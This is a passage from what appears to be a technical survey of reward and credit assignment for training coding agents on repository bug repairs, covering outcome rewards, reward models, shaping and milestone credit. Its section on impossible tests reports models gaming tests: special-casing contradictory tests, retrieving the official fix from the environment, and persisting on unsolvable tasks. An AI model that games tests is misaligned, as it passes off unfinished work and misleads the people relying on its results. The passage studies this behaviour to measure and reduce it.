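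## Test results as the only reward for repairs in real repositories

Unlike in a contest problem, an agent repairing a bug in a real repository has to find the relevant files, run commands to see how the code behaves, edit the code and test the result, in whatever order it chooses. This can take tens or hundreds of turns. Most of them produce no new program, so rules that score every attempt, like Kevin's or µCode's, have little to score. Many trainers instead give the whole session one pass or fail at the end, as RLEF did.

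*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the data company Snowflake, trained small open models this way and documented what worked and what went wrong.

### One reward for up to 100 turns

The policy reads an issue, which is a written report of the bug. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for replacing text in a file. It gets at most 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and it must submit its work explicitly. The reward $R$ is 1 if the tests give the results they should after a correct fix, and 0 otherwise. The policy attempts each task in eight sessions, and session $i$ gets the advantage

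$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8).$$

This is GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. If only one of the eight sessions succeeds, each of its turns gets +0.875 and each turn in the other seven gets −0.125.

The update averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a 100-turn session counts for much more than a 5-turn session. When Liu and colleagues gave long and short sessions equal weight instead, the average success rate during training fell from 52.6% to 49.2%.

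### Credit for turns that the harness repaired

The *harness* is the program that carries out the policy's commands and returns the output. If the policy writes a malformed command, many harnesses return a hint about the syntax and let the session continue. If the session then succeeds, the malformed turn shares the reward. Liu and colleagues object that this reinforces behavior that the harness corrected.

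Averaging over more sessions doesn't remove this problem. If a hint always lets the policy recover from a malformed command, the command doesn't affect the result, so its average advantage is zero. That credit is correct for such an environment, but it means that nothing discourages the policy from making the mistake.

Their solution is a *gated reward*. A session ends at once with a reward of zero if the model issues a malformed command, runs out of turns or tokens, submits with the wrong command, or repeats the same command too often. If half the other sessions succeed, a malformed command now lowers the expected reward by about half a point.

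To test the gate, they repeatedly trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 160 tasks that it could already solve at least once in four attempts. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With a public recipe that didn't penalize malformed turns, success rose to about 70% and collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. With the gate, success rose to 74.5% but began to collapse at the 42nd pass, again with formatting problems.

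The gate had missed some errors because a separate parser silently repaired them first. Of 13 malformed turns that Liu and colleagues wrote as a test, six still ran. They added a check on the policy's raw output, which caught all 13, and training stopped collapsing. This is the best evidence for their explanation, since only the format check changed. Success stayed around 80% until they fixed several engineering faults, such as mismatched numerical precision between the software that ran the policy and the software that trained it. Success then rose to 95.8%.

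Hints don't always ruin training, though. Liu and colleagues cite another project that trained successfully with hints, and they don't present their gate as a general rule.

### What the gate does to recovery

The gate checks only the form of an action, so all four turns of the invented session could pass it, including any with a wrong edit. The policy can therefore still get training in dropping a wrong hypothesis, but not in correcting a malformed command.

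The rule against repeated commands comes closer to penalizing good debugging. It ends the session at the second repeat of a command with no successful edit in between. A bug that depends on the timing of two requests may appear in one run but not the next, so running the same test three times is a sensible way to investigate it. Liu and colleagues turned this rule off in their later runs.

In those runs they also lowered the reward for malformed output to −1, while a session that ran out of turns still got 0. They argue that penalizing sessions for running out of turns would discourage exploration. Suppose one of eight sessions ends in a malformed command and the other seven run out of turns. The mean reward is −0.125, and subtracting it gives each of those seven +0.125. A policy can thus be rewarded slightly for continuing to work on a bug that it never fixes.

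Penalties for long sessions had a much worse effect. They raised the success rate to 60.0% at update 250, but it fell to 20.3% by update 350. Liu and colleagues point out that under such a penalty, a session that breaks off after two turns can score better than one that makes a real attempt and fails after a hundred. They didn't show that this caused the collapse, but it is a good reason to be careful about penalizing a debugging assistant for the number of turns it takes.

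The gate's overall effect on recovery is unclear because the evaluation was less strict than the training. During evaluation, the harness explained malformed commands and let the model continue, and it responded to repeated commands by suggesting a change of strategy. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the trained model recovered after these messages. The model may have become worse at using them, or may have needed them less often.

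### From 47.4% to 62.0%

Liu and colleagues then trained the same model on 3,606 repository tasks from the R2E-Gym collection. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. FrogNano, a project that trained the same base model on newly generated tasks, reported 61.5% after about six times as many training sessions.

The 62.0% comes from the best of many checkpoints, which Liu and colleagues chose using the same benchmark. The average between updates 300 and 500 was 58.4%, still a large gain. None of the full-scale runs removed the gate or tried rewarding individual turns. One reward per session can therefore be enough to improve a small model a lot, but the runs don't establish whether a finer rule would do better.

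The model is also far behind the best models. Its success rate on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection, was 60.5%, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the best models solve about 99% of the tasks.

### Wrong credit from faulty tests

All of this assumes that the tests are right. The usual check on a training task is that its tests fail on the original code and pass after the official fix. Liu and colleagues found 17,861 tasks that met this standard and had an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B write plausible but wrong patches for each one. The researchers' own reward program gave a wrong patch the full reward in 5,351 tasks (30.0%). The agent also tried correct patches that differed from the official one, and the tests rejected one in another 3,143 tasks (17.6%).

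In one of the loose tasks, the issue was a request for a function that inverts black-and-white images. The test called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. In one of the strict tasks, a help message omitted an option. A patch that added the option to the message got zero because the test also required the function to return the text instead of printing it, a requirement that wasn't in the issue.

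Either fault can reverse the credit in the invented session. If no test sent two requests at once, the rounding edit would pass every test and receive the full reward at turn 1. If a test required the list to be copied in one particular function, a correct copy elsewhere would fail, and the log line would share the penalty. Training on more sessions would average out the noise in uniform credit, but it would reinforce the errors caused by a faulty test.

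The audit shows only that at least one wrong patch passes, not that most do, and a language model decided which patches were wrong. But two training experiments support the audit. In one, Liu and colleagues compared 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit with 7,500 that mostly had not, using each set as training data. Training on the tasks that had passed gave higher scores at every checkpoint, by 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points according to Snowflake.

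The other experiment kept the tasks the same and changed only the tests. The researchers had an agent strengthen the loose tests of 4,889 tasks, then trained one model with the old tests and one with the new. After 200 updates, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified, more than the other model solved after 350. But by update 250 it had fully mastered only 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other model. Some of the other model's apparent mastery was probably false, but the exact share is uncertain because the two models also learned different things during training.

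Correct patches can also fail because of faults in the grading program. In the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, the program could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the same files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that 44 runs by two models failed for this reason, and that fixing the program removed the problem without any change to the patches.

Sound tests are not enough if the model can find the official fix. When the training environment still contained that fix, a 9B model went from looking beyond the starting version of the code in about 5% of sessions to doing so in 99% within 200 updates. Liu and colleagues now remove this material before training. When Cursor, the company behind the Composer models, blocked similar ways of finding the answer in an evaluation, its own model's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

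### Lucky passes

A bad session can also produce a correct patch. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this a *lucky pass* in *AGENTLENS*, and they built a tool to find such sessions without using a language model as a judge.

1. The tool labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on the history, so reading a file can count as exploration before an edit and as verification after it.
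2. It merges several successful sessions on the same task into a branching map of routes that worked. The session under examination is never part of its own map.
3. It scores the session out of 100. The score depends on how much of a known route the session covered and whether it went through the stages in a sensible order. Ten of the points come simply from passing the tests.
4. A passing session that scores below 47 is a lucky pass.

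Of 1,136 passing sessions on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 122 (10.7%) were lucky passes. About a third of these reached the fix through repeated, incoherent attempts. Another third contained an incomplete fix that the tests missed, so better tests would have rejected them. Another 12.3% of the lucky passes took a valid but unusual route. It seems unfair to call those lucky, and excluding them lowers the rate to 9.4%.

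The table shows how eight models rank by pass rate and by the average quality of their passing sessions.

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
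| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |

Every model changes rank, and GPT-4o moves up five places. Sahoo and colleagues found the same order on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise only because it solved the easy tasks.

The score has a weakness that matters for recovery. A quarter of it is a measure of coherence,

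$$\frac{F}{F+B}\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right),$$

where $F$ counts moves forward through the stages, $B$ counts moves backward, $r$ counts blind retries and $n$ is the number of moves. Going from testing back to exploration counts as a backward move. If the assistant in the invented session had responded to its failed rounding edit by searching for the place where the list is created, its coherence would have dropped. But an agent that gives up a wrong hypothesis usually has to go back and look again. A trainer who used this score as a reward could end up discouraging recovery.

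No one has shown that lucky passes do much harm as training data. Sahoo and colleagues propose training one model on high-quality passes and another on randomly chosen ones, but they didn't run the experiment. If their figures are roughly right, nearly 90% of the sessions that an outcome-only reward reinforces were at least reasonable, though the reward still credits the bad turns within them.

### Does the policy learn to look before it edits?

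Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, provide some evidence that a policy learns to write log lines even when the reward depends only on the outcome and gives no direct credit for them. They removed working features from open-source projects and trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to rebuild them, using GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 from hidden tests.

The policy made an average of 27.2 reading and searching requests before its first edit early in training, and 40.1 late in training. The number of different checks it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. The change carried over to issue repair on SWE-bench Pro, where requests before the first edit rose from 23.1 to 35.5 and checks after the last edit rose from 0.80 to 0.96. The model's success rate on another set of repair tasks, DeepSWE, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%.

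So the final reward reaches turns that only gather information, at least with 32 sessions per task to average over. It is less clear whether the extra exploration helped. Ye and colleagues compared sessions on the same task at the same point in training. Sessions in which the policy wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often, while those with more exploration than usual passed only 0.7 points more often, well within the margin of error. Under uniform credit, a habit can spread because it helps or because it tends to accompany something else that helps. It is also possible that exploration helps up to a point that most sessions had already passed.

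Their results also support the concern about faulty tests. A model trained on 3,000 filtered tasks beat one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks in all three evaluations. The filtering removed tasks with bad tests, but it also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard, so removing bad tests may explain only part of the improvement.

### When the tests cannot be met honestly

Persistence is useful only if the bug can be fixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies what models do when it can't be, using existing coding tasks with tests changed to contradict the written specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were wrong. An honest model should therefore score zero, and every pass is cheating.

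GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks in which one expected value had been altered, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Allowing several submissions with feedback gives a model more chances to repair the code, but also more chances to satisfy a bad test. On average across the models, it raised the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

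Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. On short contradictory problems, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% when a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests replaced a loose one. The strict instruction did much less on the contradictory repository tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time. When the models could also end a session by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The exact figures deserve some caution, because *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 repository tasks of one kind and 66 of 348 of the other because their altered test files were broken.

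Newer models still cheat on coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% when it was told not to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same instruction lowered the rate from 45.0% to 37.5%. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model is described as more often "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals" than its predecessor.

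Models also keep working on tasks they can't complete when cheating isn't involved. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools essential to a task and found that even the best of nine models kept going in 23.5% of cases, often using two to five times as many tokens as stopping early would have taken.

Under an outcome-only reward, reporting that the tests are wrong gets a reward of 0, like any other failure, so the policy has no reason to stop and loses nothing by trying something worse. A trainer could give a reward of 0.2 for stopping, but the policy would then gain by giving up on every real bug it had less than a 20% chance of fixing. Rewarding only correct reports avoids this, but it requires training tasks that the trainer knows are impossible, which could be created by altering tests.

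### The case for a single reward

Supporters of outcome-only reward value its simplicity. It requires no critic, no discount factor and no reward model that might misjudge a step. Liu and colleagues argue that people often credit new algorithms and data with gains that a well-tuned basic method would have achieved, and their 62.0% result is a fair example.

The reward is also hard to game when the tests are sound. A policy can't earn anything by adding log lines for show or by writing programs that merely compile, which was how partial rewards failed in Kevin's early experiments. Most of the failures in this section came from the tests or the environment, and trainers can fix both without changing how they assign credit. The experiment with strengthened tests shows that such fixes help.

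Finally, rewarding only test results lets the model choose how to solve the task. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this kind of reward lengthened sessions on SWE-bench Pro from 37.3 turns to 50.1 and shortened sessions for building a whole program from 155.1 to 122.8, without anyone setting a target length. Scoring attempts by how closely they followed known approaches would have penalized the valid but unusual solutions that Sahoo and colleagues found.

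When test results are the only reward, many sessions give the policy no training signal. Early in Arctic-SWE's training, 51.6% of sessions belonged to groups in which all eight sessions had the same result, so their advantage was zero. In about two thirds of these groups, every session had failed. Some of the failed sessions may well have contained a good diagnosis, which a reward model that scores individual steps could in principle identify.

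## Reward models that score the steps of a repository repair

Some trainers add a score for how each session went, which can distinguish between failed sessions. The simplest version is a single score for the whole session, and more detailed versions score each turn.

### SWE-RM: predicting success without running tests

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a language model to read a whole repair session, including the final patch, and answer whether the assistant resolved the issue. It answers with a single token, YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

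$$r = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

To collect training data, Shum and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt repository tasks in more than 400,000 sessions. About 100,000 were usable, and they labeled these using test results. They dropped tasks that no session had solved, because many of those had unfair tests or vague descriptions. They used two successful sessions for every failed one, the best ratio overall of the five they tried. The reward model can read 256,000 tokens at once. With a limit of 32,000, it could have scored only 12.5% of the sessions.

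SWE-RM is good at choosing among finished attempts. Using it to pick the best of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash's from 51.6% to 62.0%.

A reward model that selects well can still be bad for training. Two early versions, A and B, improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When Shum and colleagues used them as rewards, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

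Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses all the scores. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a bug. The two that succeed score 0.9 and 0.2, and the two that fail score 0.6 and 0.5. Selection picks the attempt that scored 0.9, which is a correct fix. GRPO gives the successes advantages of +1.4 and −1.4 and the failures +0.2 and −0.2, so it discourages one of the correct fixes more than either failure.

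Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen successful session scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match actual success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the sessions it scores 0.9 succeed. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

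Calibration and AUC are both sensible measures, but neither fully captures how useful a reward model's scores are for training. If every score is 0.2 too high, calibration is poor but GRPO's advantages are unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The paper derives the harm from poor calibration using a simpler update that doesn't subtract the average. AUC compares sessions across all 500 tasks, so a model can raise it by recognising easy bugs, which doesn't help to rank attempts at the same bug. A and B also differed in where their training sessions came from and in the ratio of successes to failures, so comparing them can't show which property caused the collapse.

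In the full training runs, Shum and colleagues combined the reward model's score, $r$, with the test result. A session receives $1 + r$ if the tests pass, $r$ if they fail and $r - 0.5$ if the agent never finishes, so a pass always receives at least as much as a failure. The policy trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on the test result alone. Training on the score alone improved the policy faster at first but produced a weaker policy in the end than the combined reward did. A bad reward model made the results much worse. With one trained on only 5,000 sessions, the policy solved 12.0% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Live, compared with 20.0% when it was trained with tests alone.

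SWE-RM can give different scores to sessions in a group where every attempt failed, but only because it is imperfect. A perfectly accurate version would score every failure 0, and the group would again produce no advantages. In practice, a failed session scores higher if it resembles successful ones. A session that added the log line, found the shared list and then ran out of turns might well score higher for this reason. That would be useful, but SWE-RM was not trained on labels for good diagnoses, and any credit goes to the whole session, including the wrong guess about rounding.

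### SWE-TRACE: a rubric for each bug

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines progress with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria written for one bug. The criteria can name the files or functions that should matter and the kind of change to expect. They can also cover whether the agent avoided pointless repeated checks and stayed within a reasonable number of steps. For the invented bug, a rubric might include finding where the service creates the list and copying the list for each request.

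A language model, MiniMax 2.5, wrote rubrics for the training tasks, and Han and colleagues used these rubrics to train a rubric generator. They then fitted a reward model to pairs of sessions with the Bradley–Terry formula. In some pairs, one session had passed the tests and the other had failed; in others, both sessions were plausible, and MiniMax 2.5 chose the one that followed the rubric better.

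Han and colleagues describe their method as feedback on intermediate steps. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model reads the finished session and gives it a single score $s$ between 0 and 1, which all its turns share. They combine this score with the test result as

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ m + (1-m)\,s & \text{if they pass,} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac12 < m < 1.$$

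With $m = 0.8$, failed sessions receive rewards between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1, so a successful session always receives more than a failed one.

The gap matters only in groups that contain both passes and failures, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four failed sessions have rubric scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if the first had been the only success. The policy can therefore learn from bugs it never solves, but in those groups the rubric scores influence its updates as much as test results would.

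Han and colleagues trained two models with and without the rubric score. Adding it raised the 30B model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 61.1% to 63.5% and the 4B model's from 36.2% to 38.9%, with about 10% fewer tokens per issue. These gains amount to 12 to 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 4B model already solved 37.8% before reinforcement learning, so training on tests alone made it worse, and training with the rubric improved it by only 1.1 points.

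The reward model scores single actions only after the policy has been trained. The policy proposes several next actions, the reward model scores the session so far with each one added, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. This raised the 30B model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9% and took 64 minutes per issue instead of 37. In one Django issue, the scores steered the agent away from a wrong location and towards the right one. The agent recovered by relying on the reward model's scores, without any change to the policy's parameters.

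### Potential-based shaping

A trainer can give each turn its own credit by assigning a value to every state of the repair and rewarding changes in that value. This easily goes wrong if the trainer rewards gains without penalizing losses. In an experiment described in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A debugging policy rewarded for every test it repairs, with no penalty for breaking one, could likewise earn reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test.

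Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this with *potential-based shaping*. The trainer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that says how promising each state is. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With γ = 1, riding away costs exactly as much as riding back earns, so a circle earns nothing.

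The table applies the rule to the invented session, with γ = 1 and two choices of Φ. The first is the share of passing tests, which starts at 0.6. The second starts at 0 and adds 0.5 for locating the cause and 0.5 for the fix.

| Turn | Φ after the turn: tests | Reward | Φ after the turn: cause and fix | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong guess about rounding | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: log line | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
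| 3: copy in the wrong place | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4: fix | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Unlike the test count, the second potential rewards the log line as much as the fix and doesn't penalise the misplaced copy. But someone or something has to recognise that turn 2 located the cause, because the tests don't show this.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged, because the intermediate values of Φ cancel when we add up the shaping rewards. With γ = 1, the total over a session is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The starting value is the same for every session on a bug, so it can't favour one policy over another.

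In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that the potential Φ must also be treated as zero in whatever state a session ends. In his example, one possible end state has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, adding the simple difference in potentials to the reward makes the first state look far better, even though it earns no real reward.

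In the invented session, the condition changes nothing if the outcome reward is 1. Turn 4 gets 0 − 0.5 from shaping and 1 for success, which is again 0.5. The condition matters when a session fails. If turn 4 had raised the count only from 5 tests to 9 and the session had then ended, it would get +0.4 under the simple difference but −0.5 under the strict rule. Without the condition, a policy can get reward for partial fixes and may come to prefer a reliable partial fix to a risky complete one.

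The guarantee concerns only the best policy, so a poor choice of Φ can still slow training. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the expected future reward under the best policy. With that potential, each turn's shaped reward equals the temporal-difference credit that an accurate critic would give if the rest of the session followed that policy. The share of tests passed is often a poor estimate of expected future reward, since it doesn't change when log output makes a fix much more likely.

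Shaping also has no effect under standard GRPO if the trainer adds up a session's rewards and gives every turn the total. Under the strict rule, every session's total shifts by the same amount, which GRPO then subtracts. Shaping helps only when turns receive separate credit.

### SWE-MILE: milestones in the repository

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, give turns separate credit in this way, without a reward model. Their potential has two parts.

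*Navigation* is the share of relevant files that the agent has seen. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has read its contents. Reading it again adds nothing. The list of relevant files comes from annotations in the dataset or from the files changed in the official fix.

*Verification* is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty for breaking others. If any previously passing test now fails, the penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that now fail. Without the fixed 0.1, one broken test would barely lower the score, because a repository may have a hundred times as many passing tests as failing ones.

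The full potential is

$$\Phi = 0.05\,\Phi_{\text{navigation}} + 0.2\,\Phi_{\text{verification}},$$

and each step earns the change in Φ. Because a correct edit usually depends on earlier searching, Cui and colleagues also pass a small part of each change back to the turns before it. If $r_t$ is the change at turn $t$, that turn's credit is

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2 \sum_{u > t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u,$$

with a further 0.25 deducted for malformed output.

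Running the tests after every edit would slow the agent down. Cui and colleagues therefore repeat each edit in a second copy of the repository and test it there while the agent keeps working. This added about 2 seconds per session on average, compared with more than 5 minutes for writing the agent's replies.

Suppose the invented bug has one relevant file, and the assistant first opens it to add the log line. The four turns then get the following credit.

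| Turn | Change in Φ | Credit including later changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong guess about rounding | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2: log line | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3: copy in the wrong place | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4: fix | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The log line scores higher than the wrong guess and the misplaced copy, but its direct credit is for opening the right file. If the assistant had read that file at turn 1, the log line would get only a share of the credit for the later fix, even though its output revealed the cause.

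Cui and colleagues add this credit to an ordinary outcome advantage, which is the session's result minus the average result of the other sessions on the same task. If the invented session was the only success among four, its outcome advantage is 1 and the totals for its turns are 1.04, 1.08, 1.01 and 1.24. The milestones barely change how strongly training reinforces the wrong guess.

Milestone rewards matter more when nearly all the sessions have the same result. Cui and colleagues run 16 sessions per task. If only one succeeds, each failed session has an outcome advantage of −0.07, and the 0.05 reward for opening the right file cancels most of the penalty on that turn. If all 16 fail, they discard the group, so SWE-MILE doesn't use milestones in the groups where an outcome-only reward provides no training signal.

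The method still worked well. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and then removed parts of the credit in turn.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per session on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Final test result only | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE without verification | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
| SWE-MILE without credit from later turns | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94 |
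| SWE-MILE without navigation | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

Adding milestones raised scores by more than four points on both benchmarks. Every part contributed, with test results contributing the most. Training on the final result alone lengthened sessions by nearly half, while the full method solved more issues with almost no extra turns.

Some of the shortening may come from how the full method rewards sessions that pass the tests but run out of turns. It lowers their reward according to how long the agent continued after the fix, whereas the outcome-only version always gives 0.6. This discourages needless work after a fix, regardless of the milestones. The figures also come from each method's best checkpoint, so they probably overstate how well every method performs.

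Cui and colleagues also re-created SWE-TRACE in the same setting, using Qwen3.8-27B to write the rubrics and judge the sessions. Their version reached 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for GRPO. That gain is close to what Han and colleagues reported, which makes their result more credible.

SWE-MILE is inspired by potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee doesn't cover it, because Φ doesn't return to zero at the end of a session and each turn receives only a fraction of the later changes. Too much weight on the milestones lowered success rates, especially for the verification part. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong milestone rewards may suppress exploration.

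### Routes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to these methods is that whoever writes the milestones has to guess what a good repair looks like. An agent might fix the shared list in a different file from the official patch, or remove the list by restructuring the code. Both repairs could be correct, but a rubric that names the expected function would mark them down. The tool for finding lucky passes had the same problem with valid but unusual approaches.

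SWE-TRACE's rule that a pass always scores higher than a failure only partly answers the objection that rubrics penalize unexpected fixes. Suppose all four sessions on a bug succeed, but the rubric gives three of them 0.9 and the fourth, which took an unexpected route, 0.5. GRPO then assigns the unexpected fix an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. With an outcome-only reward, all four advantages would be zero. The objection therefore applies most strongly to bugs that the policy already solves reliably, where the rubric gradually trains it to solve them in the expected way.

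How much this matters depends on the bugs. Han and colleagues built their training corpus by having a language model insert bugs into chosen functions. The best fix for such a bug is usually to undo the change, so the expected location of the fix is a more reliable guide for these bugs than for real issues, where several designs may be reasonable.

Cui and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they give full verification credit to any patch that produces the target test results. An agent that never opens the expected files misses a bonus of at most 0.05. That bonus is small compared with the outcome advantage in most groups, but not on tasks that nearly every session solves.

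A route can still lose credit because of the order of its steps. Suppose the assistant restructures the code, breaking all six passing tests, and completes the fix at the next turn. The restructuring gets −0.12 for the broken tests and about +0.06 from the later fix, so its milestone credit is negative even though the plan was sound. A successful outcome will often outweigh this, but in a failed session the same penalty discourages persistence by making the policy less likely to try such a plan again.

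Strict potential-based shaping offers more protection. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. A trainer could therefore correct a milestone list after noticing that it missed a valid route. The protection is rather theoretical, though, because a policy that has stopped trying unusual routes may never learn that they work.

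A better rubric might help more. A criterion such as "confirmed the cause before editing" allows many more repair routes than one that names a file, and it would reward the log line directly. Rubrics don't have to come from a reference solution, and some draw on conversations with users. Neither Han and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues measured how often their scores mark down a correct but unexpected repair, so the size of the problem is unknown.

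### Does credit need to be precise?

All of this assumes that training improves when credit goes to the right turns. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption, but its tasks did not involve debugging. In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B acted as a customer service agent for a shop, looking up orders and changing a database. SWE-bench appears only in a table of how different benchmarks check their results.

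In each of up to five repetitions, the researchers collected one batch of sessions and trained every version of the policy on it, so the versions differed only in their method of assigning credit. The table shows the average share of the required database changes that each policy made correctly on new tasks.

| Session's reward | Turns that receive the credit | Required changes made |
|---|---|---|
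| No training | – | 52.2% |
| Success or failure | All turns | 48.4% |
| Share of changes made | All turns | 56.3% |
| Share of changes made | Turns where the database improved | 51.0% |
| Share of changes made | Random turns | 51.3% |

Rewarding partial success helped only when the credit was spread across all the turns. Concentrating the credit on turns that made visible progress worked no better than concentrating it on random turns.

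Visible progress covers very little of the work. In 98% of sessions, all the visible progress came in one turn, the final write to the database. A successful session needed five to eight tool calls, and most of the earlier ones only looked things up. Rewarding visible progress therefore credited the final write but not the lookups the agent needed to know what to write.

A further experiment with a different model, ToolACE-2-8B, supports this account. Zhou and colleagues spread a fixed amount of credit over more and more turns, with 20 repetitions. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over every turn. Spreading it over all the tool calls did as well as using every turn.

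Giving credit only for changes in the test count has the same flaw, so the finding is a good argument against assigning credit by test counts alone.

This argument is weaker against SWE-MILE, which keeps the outcome advantage on every turn and adds milestone credit on top. Its navigation credit rewards looking things up, and its backward credit assigns credit to the turns before an edit. Removing either lowered success, as Zhou and colleagues' account would predict.

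Zhou and colleagues report a more troubling result for precise credit. They used the known solutions to credit the lookups that mattered, and with Qwen3-8B this still did no better than uniform credit. But they ran the experiment only four times and trained some versions in separate runs, so they treat the result as a rough indication. Their real-model experiments also cover only the first update to the policy. Uniform credit may be safer for a single noisy update but slower over hundreds of updates, during which more precise credit could save many sessions.

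Zhou and colleagues recommend a check that keeps the amount of step-level credit the same but assigns it to random turns. If SWE-MILE worked equally well with its milestone credit shuffled this way, its gains would have to come from something other than identifying the useful turns. Cui and colleagues did not run that comparison.

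## Human preferences over single replies and over whole conversations

A person reading a debugging session can recognise a sensible question or a useful log line without a test count or a list of milestones. How much credit each turn gets from that judgement depends on when the person makes it. Some annotators judge a reply before anyone has tried it, and others first see how the session ended.

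### Picking the better next reply

In the standard method, an annotator reads the conversation so far and picks the better of two possible next replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of such judgements, is a typical example. Two different models wrote the replies, and three to five people judged each pair independently. They judged only the last reply in the conversation. For code, they also considered whether it had enough comments and followed an established style.

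Suppose an annotator compares two replies at turn 1 of the invented session, where the user has reported wrong totals. One reply blames rounding, explains how rounding errors build up and edits the code. The other says that the cause is unclear and asks to add a log line. Many annotators would probably pick the first, because it looks like a complete fix and the second leaves the user with the same bug and one more step. If they then learned that the rounding edit changed nothing and that the log line exposed the shared list, most would reverse their choice.

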